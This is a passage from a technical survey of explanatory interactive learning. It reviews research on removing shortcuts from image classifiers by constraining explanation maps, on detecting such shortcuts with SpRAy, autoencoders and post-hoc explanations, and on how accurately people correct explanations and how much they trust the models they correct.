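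The experiment used three versions of the dataset, each with a different shortcut: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background category that matched the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. In each version, the shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test set it matched in 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. Each dataset had 20,000 training images and 5,000 images in each test set.

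The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, from scratch. They also trained ViT-B/16, a transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The uncorrected ResNet18 learned the shortcuts as intended. As the correlation became stronger, its accuracy rose on the ordinary test and fell on the shifted one. It relied especially heavily on the coloured square. Even when the square matched the label only half the time, the network was more accurate when shown the square alone than the clothing alone.

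They then tested four training objectives, each of which adds a term to the usual loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · L_objective

The rationale E is the outline of the clothing, with a 1 for every pixel inside it and a 0 for every pixel outside. The attribution map a gives each pixel a share of the total attribution, so the shares add up to 1. The objectives are:

- *Sufficiency*: L = cross-entropy(f(x_E), y). Here x_E is a copy of the image in which the average background colour replaces everything outside the clothing. The network has to give the correct label y from the clothing alone.
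- *Uncertainty*: L = KL(f(x_U), uniform). Here x_U is a copy with a disc covering the clothing. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, so the term is zero when the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%.
- *Invariance*: L = Σₚ aₚ(1 − Eₚ). This is the share of the attribution that lies outside the clothing.
- *Alignment*: L = 1 − cos(a, E). The cosine measures how similar the map is to the outline, so the term is smallest when the attribution covers the clothing evenly.

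The Sufficiency and Uncertainty objectives use the rationale to change the images, much as CAIPI does to make its altered copies. Invariance and Alignment use it to constrain the map, like the penalties in the previous section. Dembinsky and colleagues used the input gradient as the map during training. They tested each objective separately and then all four together.

### Which objectives changed the model's behaviour?

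Sufficiency, which trains on masked images, raised accuracy on the shifted test set the most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and Alignment, which constrain the attribution map, raised it by at most 1.6 points. But they improved plausibility much more than Sufficiency did, increasing the share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average.

For input-gradient maps, the gain in plausibility mainly shows that training reduced the Invariance term, as it was designed to do. When the network predicts the right class, the share of attribution inside the clothing equals one minus that term. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it directly.

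To measure reliance, the researchers tested each network on images that showed only the clothing and on images that showed only the shortcut. They then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

Φ = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

Sufficiency produced the most consistent shift towards the clothing, mainly for coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. It also improved shifted accuracy most in these cases, so the gains probably came from dropping the shortcut. Uncertainty sometimes made the network less accurate on the shortcut alone, but it often made it less accurate on the clothing as well. A rise in Φ is therefore not enough to show that the network has dropped the shortcut, because Φ can rise even when the network has become less accurate on both.

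Masking worked less well for the colour tint, because the tint also covers the clothing and so remains visible after masking. Constraining the map has the same weakness, since a network can use the tint on a shirt while its map stays entirely inside the shirt. With the tint, Invariance and Alignment became more competitive with Sufficiency, but their gains were small and inconsistent. To rule out this shortcut, someone would have to specify which property of the clothing counts.

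The reported gains in accuracy are probably too high. For each objective and dataset, the researchers tried five values of λ, kept the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, and reported that accuracy. (An appendix describes tuning λ on the validation set instead, which doesn't match the main text.) Picking the best of five results favours lucky ones, and a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no shifted test set to choose with. The comparison between objectives is safer because they all had this advantage, but some of the 1.6 points may be due to selection.

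Combining the four objectives helped on some of the datasets with coloured squares but often greatly reduced accuracy on the ordinary test, so their separate benefits did not add up. The researchers chose the best λ for each objective separately and did not tune the combination, so a tuned combination might do better. The transformer was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve, but its results led to the same conclusions.

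### Does higher fidelity settle the question?

If a plausible map can be misleading, it seems natural to check its fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues did this by deleting pixels step by step, beginning with those that had the highest attribution. After each step i, they recorded whether the network still predicted the same class, with Mᵢ = 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. They then did the same beginning with the lowest attribution, which gave Lᵢ. The score over n steps is

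DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

The Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) is high when a map ranks the pixels correctly, because deleting the top-ranked pixels then changes the prediction quickly, while deleting the bottom-ranked ones leaves it unchanged for many steps. The second factor gives early steps more weight. With 20 steps, it is 1 at the first step and about 0.17 at the tenth.

Fidelity did not always improve when the other measurements did. Invariance and Alignment improved it in some cases, mostly for gradient-based maps, but Sufficiency often reduced it in ResNet18. For example, when backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved shifted accuracy and increased reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested.

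The combined objective gave an even stranger result for coloured squares at 95%. Shifted accuracy rose, reliance moved towards the clothing and the maps highlighted the clothing much more, yet fidelity fell. The researchers think training changed the maps more than it changed the network. The network was still somewhat sensitive to the square, but the new maps no longer showed that sensitivity.

High fidelity doesn't prove that a model is good either. A network that relies on the square can have a map that correctly highlights it, as the background classifier did in the worked example. Such a map helps people find shortcuts. If the fidelity score falls after a correction, the old shortcut may just have been easier to explain than the new mixture of evidence.

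### The same disagreement in chest X-rays

The images in this experiment were artificial, but an earlier study found a similar gap in medical data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected models that generalise well to have saliency maps that highlight the right anatomy. They first tested this on simple drawings containing one or two crosses and a small box whose position revealed the answer. Better maps went with better performance on these drawings, but mostly not on X-rays.

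One X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections differed visibly. In the other task, detecting pneumonia, the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body was correlated with the disease, and this correlation reversed in the test. Boxes marked the parts of the lungs that showed pneumonia.

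Viviano and colleagues compared five corrections. One trains the network on masked images, in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the original and the masked image. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these representations apart and the main network to make them indistinguishable. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, and the fifth correction, Ross and colleagues' loss, is similar.

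The table shows performance on the shifted test sets as AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Overlap measures how closely the input-gradient map matches the mask, where 1 is a perfect match. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
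| Uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Trained on masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but training on masked images gave the highest AUC with slightly less overlap than the uncorrected model. The two measurements disagreed more clearly in the pneumonia results. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 without improving overlap, while GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing.

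GradMask may still have removed the shortcut from the pneumonia model. The uncorrected model's AUC of 0.20 means that it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, as expected if it followed the direction of the X-rays. The corrected model's AUC of 0.49 could mean that it had stopped following the direction but hadn't learned to recognise pneumonia. The overlap score doesn't measure whether a model has dropped a shortcut or whether it has learned the task.

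Ross and colleagues' loss did badly here, although it had done well on images with decoy squares. The strength of the penalty may be part of the reason. Viviano and colleagues tried values of λ₁ only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. However, the two settings are hard to compare because the data and networks were so different.

The corrections could also worsen performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On a version of the pneumonia data without the correlation, the uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with training on masked images.

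These results don't prove that maps and performance are unrelated. The researchers acknowledge that the datasets were small and the shifts extreme. The masks were also imperfect standards. A map can closely match a circle in the middle of a chest X-ray without highlighting the heart, and a model can find misleading features inside a mask as well as outside it.

### Correcting one kind of map may not correct the others

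Another reason for caution is that maps can be computed in many ways. In the worked example, flattening the curve hid the background in the gradient-based map. A map made by removing each feature in turn would still show it, because removing the background lowers z by 2, while removing the bird lowers it by only 0.2.

Dembinsky and colleagues found this pattern in their networks. They trained with input gradients, and plausibility improved most for explanations from input gradients and two closely related methods. It improved less, and less consistently, for three methods that work by hiding parts of the image, including LIME, which the previous section described. Anyone who trains a model with one kind of explanation should therefore inspect it with another.

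In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) used Decoy MNIST to test whether penalising several kinds of map at once would help. They measured how much of the decoy square each map still highlighted. Penalising Grad-CAM alone reduced this share from 39% to 1.5% for Grad-CAM, but only from 60% to 33% for LIME and from 41% to 21% for integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

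Penalising both Grad-CAM and input gradients reduced the share of the square highlighted by integrated gradients to 2%, but LIME still highlighted 30%. Adding a third penalty, based on influence functions, lowered the LIME figure only to 28%. Accuracy on the shifted test set hardly changed, since the input-gradient penalty alone had recovered all the lost accuracy.

This suggests that the remaining highlights in the LIME maps did not indicate serious shortcut use. The mismatch between maps and accuracy was even clearer with HINT, which rewards attention to the digit. HINT recovered most of the lost accuracy, but its Grad-CAM maps highlighted more of the square than before, 47% instead of 39%. Someone looking only at those maps would have concluded that the correction had made the model worse.

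### Better focus and lower accuracy in gender classification

The gender-classification study by Satriani and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret better-looking maps without a shifted test set. In 16 of their 22 variants, the maps overlapped more with the person's outline than the uncorrected model's maps did, but accuracy was lower than the uncorrected model's. The highest accuracy of any variant was 75.42%, compared with 74.58% for the uncorrected model.

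Satriani and colleagues also report that the corrections made the classifier fairer. Men accounted for 46.2% of the uncorrected model's errors and women for 53.8%, while in the variant with the highest overlap the split was 48% to 52%. But the split became more even because this variant made more mistakes on both groups, especially on men. Misclassified men rose from about 11.7% of all test images to 16.3%, and misclassified women from 13.7% to 17.6%.

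The researchers could have tested whether the classifier had stopped using a shortcut by running it on photos of people in settings associated with the other gender in the training data.

### When do plausible explanations help?

Dembinsky and colleagues tested objectives from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which reported more encouraging results on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Earlier research had found that training on human rationales for this task helped no more than training on random image regions, so Ying and colleagues included random regions as a control.

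One of the datasets, CLEVR-XAI, consists of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. In the shifted test set, question types common in training were rare, and vice versa. The uncorrected model answered 36.8% of these questions correctly. Training with all four objectives raised this to 43.8%, but accuracy fell to 33.3% when random regions replaced the rationales. The improvement therefore depended on the information in the rationales.

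Alignment alone raised accuracy to 41.6%, slightly above Sufficiency's 40.9%. This disagrees with the later results on clothing. The type of input may explain some of the difference. The question-answering models received a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, so a rationale could identify which objects mattered. In the clothing images, the network itself had to separate the object from the shortcut. The shifts also differed. The question-answering shift changed the mix of questions, while the clothing shift broke the link between a visible feature and the label.

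Even here, the best model's improvement did not come from more plausible explanations. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the correlation between the model's ranking of the objects and the human ranking. It was 0.29 for the uncorrected model and 0.23 for the most accurate one. Across all their models on this dataset, plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy, at about 0.14.

The result changed when they took fidelity into account. They grouped four million individual predictions by how well the explanation reflected what the model used. In the group with the highest fidelity, the model was right about 90% of the time when its explanation was most plausible and about 12.5% when it was least plausible. In the group with the lowest fidelity, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This makes sense, because a plausible explanation can only be evidence of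 good reasoning if it describes the model's reasoning. But this is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making a faithful explanation more plausible would correct the model.

Ying and colleagues also asked whether behavioural tests on ordinary data could replace a shifted test set. They measured how accurate the models were when given only the important objects, how uncertain they were without those objects, and how stable their answers were when unimportant objects changed. Accuracy on ordinary data alone correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three tests gave 0.85, so they did not improve the prediction. Models that pass these tests still need testing on shifted data.

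Other evidence on constraining maps directly is more favourable. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained networks to keep their attribution inside boxes drawn around objects, which take less work to draw than exact outlines. They used Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image, so the labels alone could not have corrected the model. They report that a small number of boxes was enough to improve accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Some of their networks were also designed so that each pixel's attribution is its actual contribution to the output, which leaves less room for the map to misrepresent the model.

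Defenders of these methods can also argue that the choice of rationale matters. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained a network to find the tips of cracks in metal from measurements of how the surface had moved. An ordinary network relied mainly on the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors. The researchers calculated the stress around the tip from an established formula in fracture mechanics and trained their network's explanation map to match it. Their rationale came from the physics that makes a crack tip detectable, whereas an outline around a shirt only shows where the shirt is. Dembinsky and colleagues cite this study as a reason not to dismiss constraints on maps altogether.

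Talies and colleagues also trained networks with deliberately misleading explanation targets in the corners of the image. The resulting explanation maps matched their targets less closely than maps trained on stress-based targets did, which suggests that a network can't learn every explanation equally well. But the maps did move towards the corners, and the networks could still find the crack tips. This is direct evidence that training can change a model's explanation without a matching change in what the model can do.

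Talies and colleagues report that training towards the stress field improved generalisation. They measured this by reliability, the share of images in which the network marked exactly one connected patch as the crack tip. A single patch in the wrong place would also count, so the measure doesn't show whether the network found the tip.

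## Can people find the shortcut and correct it reliably?

In most experiments so far, researchers planted the shortcut themselves, and software supplied the corrections from stored masks. In practice, someone has to notice the copyright tag or the agar before anyone can correct it, and people's corrections may be careless or wrong. The evidence suggests that people correct an explanation fairly well when they know what the model should rely on, but often miss a shortcut they don't already suspect.

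### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to read attribution maps one at a time, which can work if the shortcut is common. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the copyright tag, so someone who checked ten at random would have had an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% had carried it, the chance would have been just under 10%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to cover a whole dataset with much less reading. It has four steps:

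1. Software computes an attribution map for every image of a class.
2. It measures how similar each map is to the others.
3. A method called spectral clustering uses these similarities to sort the maps into groups.
4. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether they show a sensible way of recognising the class.

A small example shows how the third step works. Suppose there are four maps, two that highlight the horse and two that highlight the lower left corner. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and maps of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. The software puts these similarities in a matrix A and each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal of a matrix D. In the simplest version of the method, it then computes the eigenvalues of

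L = D − A

which are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. If the two kinds of map had nothing in common, the first two eigenvalues would both be 0. The number of small eigenvalues before the first big jump therefore suggests how many groups there are, in this case two. The eigenvector that belongs to 0.4 is (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs show which maps go together.

For the older horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between the two formats. If so, a shortcut that appears in a different place in every image would be harder to find with SpRAy.

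SpRAy also helped the researchers discover that their neural network was using the padding in pictures to recognise aeroplanes. They had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty categories by hand. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large jumps, which suggested that the network was using several very different strategies. When the researchers changed how they padded the pictures, the network's output changed considerably.

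SpRAy can find shortcuts that have no fixed location. Delzer and Bender describe a test on handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and the rest white. The maps formed two clear groups, one for zeros the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger analyses by plotting the result of the spectral step in two dimensions, so that a person can see the groups. The groups can also replace missing group labels in some of the remedies compared in a later section.

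But SpRAy can't identify which groups are a problem. Horses seen from the side and from the front might also form separate groups, and both would be good evidence.

### Searching the data instead of the model

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) argue that heatmaps reveal only shortcuts that have a location in the image. Their method instead searches the dataset for properties that predict the label.

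A *variational autoencoder* consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. Müller and colleagues used a version designed so that each number tends to describe a separate property, such as brightness, colour or orientation. Each list contained 10 or 32 numbers, depending on the dataset.

They then ranked the numbers by how well they predict the label, in two ways. One was to compare how a number is distributed in each pair of classes and keep the largest difference. They measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. The second way was to train a linear classifier on the numbers and add up the sizes of its weights:

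pred(zⱼ) = Σ_c |θ_jc|

Here zⱼ is the j-th number and θ_jc is the weight that connects it to class c.

A high rank shows only that a property predicts the label, so legitimate properties, such as a bird's shape, should rank highly too. A person therefore has to find out what each number means. The software takes one image, varies a single number from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset, and decodes each version to produce a strip of pictures in which one property gradually changes. In one strip made from a set of lemon photographs, for example, the zoom level changed. Close-ups were more common among the bad lemons, so a model could use the zoom level instead of the condition of the fruit.

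The table shows where the shortcut ranked in each of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance between classes | Rank by classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 2nd of 32 | 3rd of 32 |
| Celebrity photographs | gender | 3rd of 32 | 3rd of 32 |
| Coloured digits | colour | 1st of 32 | 1st of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | patient's position | 1st of 32 | 2nd of 32 |
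| Lemons | zoom level | 1st of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| Speech recordings | silence at the start | 2nd of 32 | 2nd of 32 |

A person would have needed to view only the top three strips in each case. On the celebrity photographs, heatmaps from an ordinary classifier highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which didn't make the link with gender obvious.

Müller and colleagues say they were the first to find the shortcut in the lemon dataset. But researchers already knew about most of the other shortcuts, and a shortcut is easier to recognise in a strip of pictures when you know it is there. The rankings don't measure how often someone without that knowledge would spot a shortcut.

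A strip can also be hard to read because one number may mix several properties. On the X-rays, for example, the appearance of the lungs could change along with the patient's position. The method is sensitive to settings such as how many numbers the encoder uses. Because it examines the data, it can find only features that a classifier might use as shortcuts. The copyright tag was in the training data for both horse classifiers, but only one relied on it.

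### Do explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three common kinds of explanation: attribution maps, concept scores and lists of influential training examples. They trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or distinguish ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

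They also checked that the models used these shortcuts. For example, they added the tag to images that a model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the model switched to the class with the tag. They counted a model as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time. To count as clean, a model had to switch less than 10% of the time for all three shortcuts.

The researchers measured how similar two attribution maps looked on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for input gradients.

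| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, image with the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Clean model, image with the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Both models, image without the tag: similarity between their maps | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Model that relies on the blur, image with the blur: similarity to a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

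The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it. But the clean models' maps highlighted the tag nearly as much, and slightly more on the dog photographs, although these models hardly used it. Someone who sees a highlighted tag therefore has to edit the images to find out whether the model relies on it.

The third row represents someone who checks a model on ordinary images, without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning in this case. The two models' maps did differ, since their similarity was weak by the paper's own scale. But a person checking a model normally has no clean version to compare it with, and couldn't tell from a difference between two maps that they should look for a hospital tag. Guided backpropagation, another way of computing maps, best highlighted the tag on the hand X-rays, with a similarity of 0.81. But on images without the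 tag, its maps for the two models were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.75.

The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. A blur has no distinctive shape to highlight, and the maps barely resembled the blurred area.

In TCAV, the concept method they tested, a person collects example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the software finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them from other images. It then measures how much a class score changes in that direction. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not reliance on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV scores did not differ significantly between models with shortcuts and clean models.

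The example-based method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a test image with the tag, more tagged images appeared near the top of the list if the model relied on the tag. But someone has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top images have in common. One standard measure of a list's quality is the share of top images from the same class as the test image. This share was higher for models with a shortcut, so a person who trusted it could prefer the worse model.

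The researchers then asked 200 people to assess dog classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation or only the predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings.

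| Explanation | No warning: clean model | No warning: model with a shortcut | Warning: clean model | Warning: model with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the models with a shortcut one point lower than people who saw only predictions, but their rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected these models.

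Adebayo and colleagues explain these failures by noting that each method can confirm a shortcut only if the person already suspects it. To find a shortcut with an attribution map, a person has to look at an image that contains it, ask for the explanation of the class it is linked to, and recognise the highlighted part as a problem. With concept scores, they have to think of the concept, and with influential examples, they have to pick the right test image. Earlier studies may have been more optimistic because their users often knew which shortcut to look for. In the sugar-beet study, the suspicion came from an implausibly high score.

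Automatic searches can help only if they pick up the right feature. The researchers tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. They did not test SpRAy, which ensures that the rare images with a tag are included in the analysis. But SpRAy starts from attribution maps, so it would have the same trouble with blur as they do.

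### How accurately do people correct explanations?

People do better once they know what counts as proper evidence. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 713 participants in total to test whether the order in which people see a model's mistakes affects their corrections. An earlier study had suggested that people rely on a system too much if they see correct answers first and underestimate it if they see errors first, but participants in that study couldn't correct the system.

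In the new experiments, people saw blurred photographs that each contained one face, with a box that supposedly showed why the model had detected a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, but they couldn't resize it. Some boxes fitted the face exactly, some covered a quarter of it, and some missed it completely.

The first experiment had 359 participants, who each checked 40 images. Overall, 60% of the boxes were correct in each of the three groups. Between the first and second halves, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

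The researchers measured feedback accuracy as the share of the face's true box that the participant's box covered. Accuracy averaged 76%, 75% and 76% for the three groups, so order made almost no difference overall. Image difficulty mattered far more, with 88% coverage on easy images and 62% on difficult ones.

People also tended to reject bad explanations. Their final boxes overlapped with the model's wrong boxes by only 18% on average. Even perfect corrections would have overlapped by about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face.

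People sometimes made good explanations worse. On difficult images where the model's box was exactly right, the overlap with the correct box was only 67% after their feedback. A simulated user would have left all of these boxes unchanged.

The clearest order effect was small. On difficult images with wrong boxes, participants who had seen more errors early on agreed with the model less, with an overlap of 19% compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people a little more sceptical, which helped because the boxes were wrong. Afterwards, the groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

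In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The boxes in the first session were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. After a five-second pause, supposedly to update the model, everyone saw the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were right. Feedback accuracy in that session was 78% in all three groups. The order of the sessions had no significant effect on agreement or trust, and it changed how well people corrected the wrong boxes by only a point or two. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated.

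These results about order are reassuring, but the model was fictitious and nobody retrained a model, so we don't know whether feedback of this quality would have removed a shortcut. The earlier tests with incomplete masks suggest that a gradient penalty might tolerate such feedback better than altered copies would, but a half-covered square is a different kind of error from a misplaced box.

The task also left out the hardest part of the job, which is working out what might be wrong. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to do this themselves, but here everyone already knew that the box belonged on the face.

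### Does giving feedback make people trust a model less?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less if they could correct it. They analysed the responses of 153 people who reviewed 90 images, in three rounds of 30, from a supposed face detector. One group corrected the detector's boxes and believed the system would learn from the corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong and had no reason to think the system would change.

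Every participant saw 18 errors, but the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. People who corrected boxes trusted the system less than people who didn't, and thought it was less accurate, even when it improved. The researchers had expected trust to rise if the system seemed to respond to corrections, as trust does in human teams when a leader takes people's views into account.

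One of the two groups, though, did more work on each error and also believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these two factors in a new experiment with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80%. They reused the earlier data for two of the four conditions and collected new data for the other two.

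Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes were significantly more likely to think that the system had got worse. They didn't trust it significantly less or give significantly lower estimates of its accuracy, although the difference in estimates was close to the significance threshold. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes lower trust and lower perceived accuracy as results of corrective feedback. The 2020 study supports that claim, but this experiment does so only weakly.

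The same paper describes two text experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each label. Some participants gave no feedback, others corrected the label and rated the words, and a third group also chose better words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

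Honeycutt and colleagues think subjectivity explains the difference. Whether a box is on a face is a matter of fact, so correcting it draws attention to an obvious mistake. Choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so correcting that choice may seem more like teaching the system to think as you do. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity within one experiment. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as that the highlighted words explained the classifier's decision, while the boxes were part of the detector's answer.

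A more worrying result for interactive learning is that people misjudged the system's progress. In all three experiments, the system's accuracy stayed constant and it learned nothing from the feedback. Yet participants thought it became less accurate over the three rounds of the face experiment, and more accurate in both text experiments. An interactive loop is supposed to stop when the model is good enough, but these results suggest that the person giving the corrections can't judge that by impression.

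None of this contradicts the trust study in the sugar-beet work. Participants in that study only watched a system, and seeing a bad explanation is a different experience from having to correct it.

### What should people mark, and what does it cost?

A person can mark either the region a model should ignore or the region it should use. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on small pictures of clothing with a decoy square in one corner. In one version of the dataset the corner was random, and in the other it was the same for every image in a class. They trained with Grad-CAM maps and scored how well the maps overlapped with the clothing, with 1 being a perfect match.

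| Feedback | Random corner: overlap | Random corner: accuracy | Fixed corner: overlap | Fixed corner: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 87.7% | 0.21 | 88.0% |
| Region to use | 0.44 | 85.2% | 0.44 | 84.5% |
| Region to ignore | 0.65 | 85.5% | 0.70 | 86.2% |

Marking the region to ignore produced better maps and slightly higher accuracy than marking the region to use, so Hagos and colleagues recommend it. They argue that it could also reduce the effort of giving feedback.

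The evidence for this is thin. Accuracy was highest with no feedback, and the uncorrected models' maps barely overlapped with the squares (scores of 0.05 and 0.04). In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on similar images, the uncorrected model lost much of its accuracy because of the squares, but here there was little sign of a loss. The experiment therefore can't show which feedback is better at removing a shortcut, although it does show which produced more plausible maps.

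Someone can mark a region for the model to ignore only after finding the shortcut. Outlining the clothing takes more care than drawing a box around a square, but a person can do it without suspecting a shortcut. If people often miss unfamiliar shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues found, the outline may be worth the extra effort.

Hagos and colleagues didn't measure how long it takes people to give feedback, since theirs came from stored masks, but the trust studies allow a rough estimate. Participants in the 2020 face study took about 14 minutes for 90 images, or roughly nine seconds each. In the two text experiments, people took 19 and 24 minutes for 45 passages, or about 25 and 32 seconds each. These times include instructions, questionnaires and pauses, and some participants gave only simple feedback. At ten seconds each, 1,000 boxes would take a little under three hours. That is practical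 when anyone can recognise the object, but much less so when every image needs a radiologist.

### What simulated users leave out

In a full test of human correction, real people's feedback would change a real model. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) ran such a test with a prototype described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*. The system explained each prediction, and users corrected it by changing the explanation. They corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people who used a traditional learning system. The approach also increased their understanding of the system by 52%.

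This is encouraging because it shows that people without a stored mask can use explanations to improve a model. But a shortcut is harder to notice than a mistake such as an email in the wrong folder, because a shortcut often gives the right answer until the data change.

Studies with real users are rare compared with those that use simulated ones. Pesenti and colleagues note that most work on explanatory interactive learning focuses on algorithms rather than the people who use them.

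Simulated users are cheap, give every method the same feedback, and let anyone repeat the experiment. They are well suited to testing whether a training method can use a good correction. But a simulated user already has the right answer for every image, so it can't overlook a shortcut or damage a correct explanation.

People's errors also follow patterns that random noise would not reproduce. In the face experiments, people were less accurate on difficult images and when the model's box started in the wrong place, which is when their corrections would be most useful. Researchers could make simulated users more realistic by giving them these measured errors. They could also withhold the mask for any shortcut that people failed to notice when inspecting the same explanations.

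## How can domain knowledge be written as rules and built into training?

A rule applies to every example it covers, not just to one image as a mask does. The plant scientist in the sugar-beet study in effect supplied a rule when she decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. Researchers build rules into training by penalising outputs that break them, by using a logic program to derive the label from recognised concepts, or by giving a rule a weight that the user can change later. They developed these methods mostly for other purposes, such as reducing the number of labels needed or keeping outputs consistent. Whether a rule also stops a model from using a shortcut depends on what the rule constrains.

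### Penalising outputs that break a rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a term to the training loss that grows as the outputs become less likely to satisfy a rule. The rule α is a logical statement about yes-or-no outputs, and the network gives each output i a probability pᵢ. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is

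L(α, p) = −log Σ_x ( Π_{i true in x} pᵢ · Π_{i false in x} (1 − pᵢ) )

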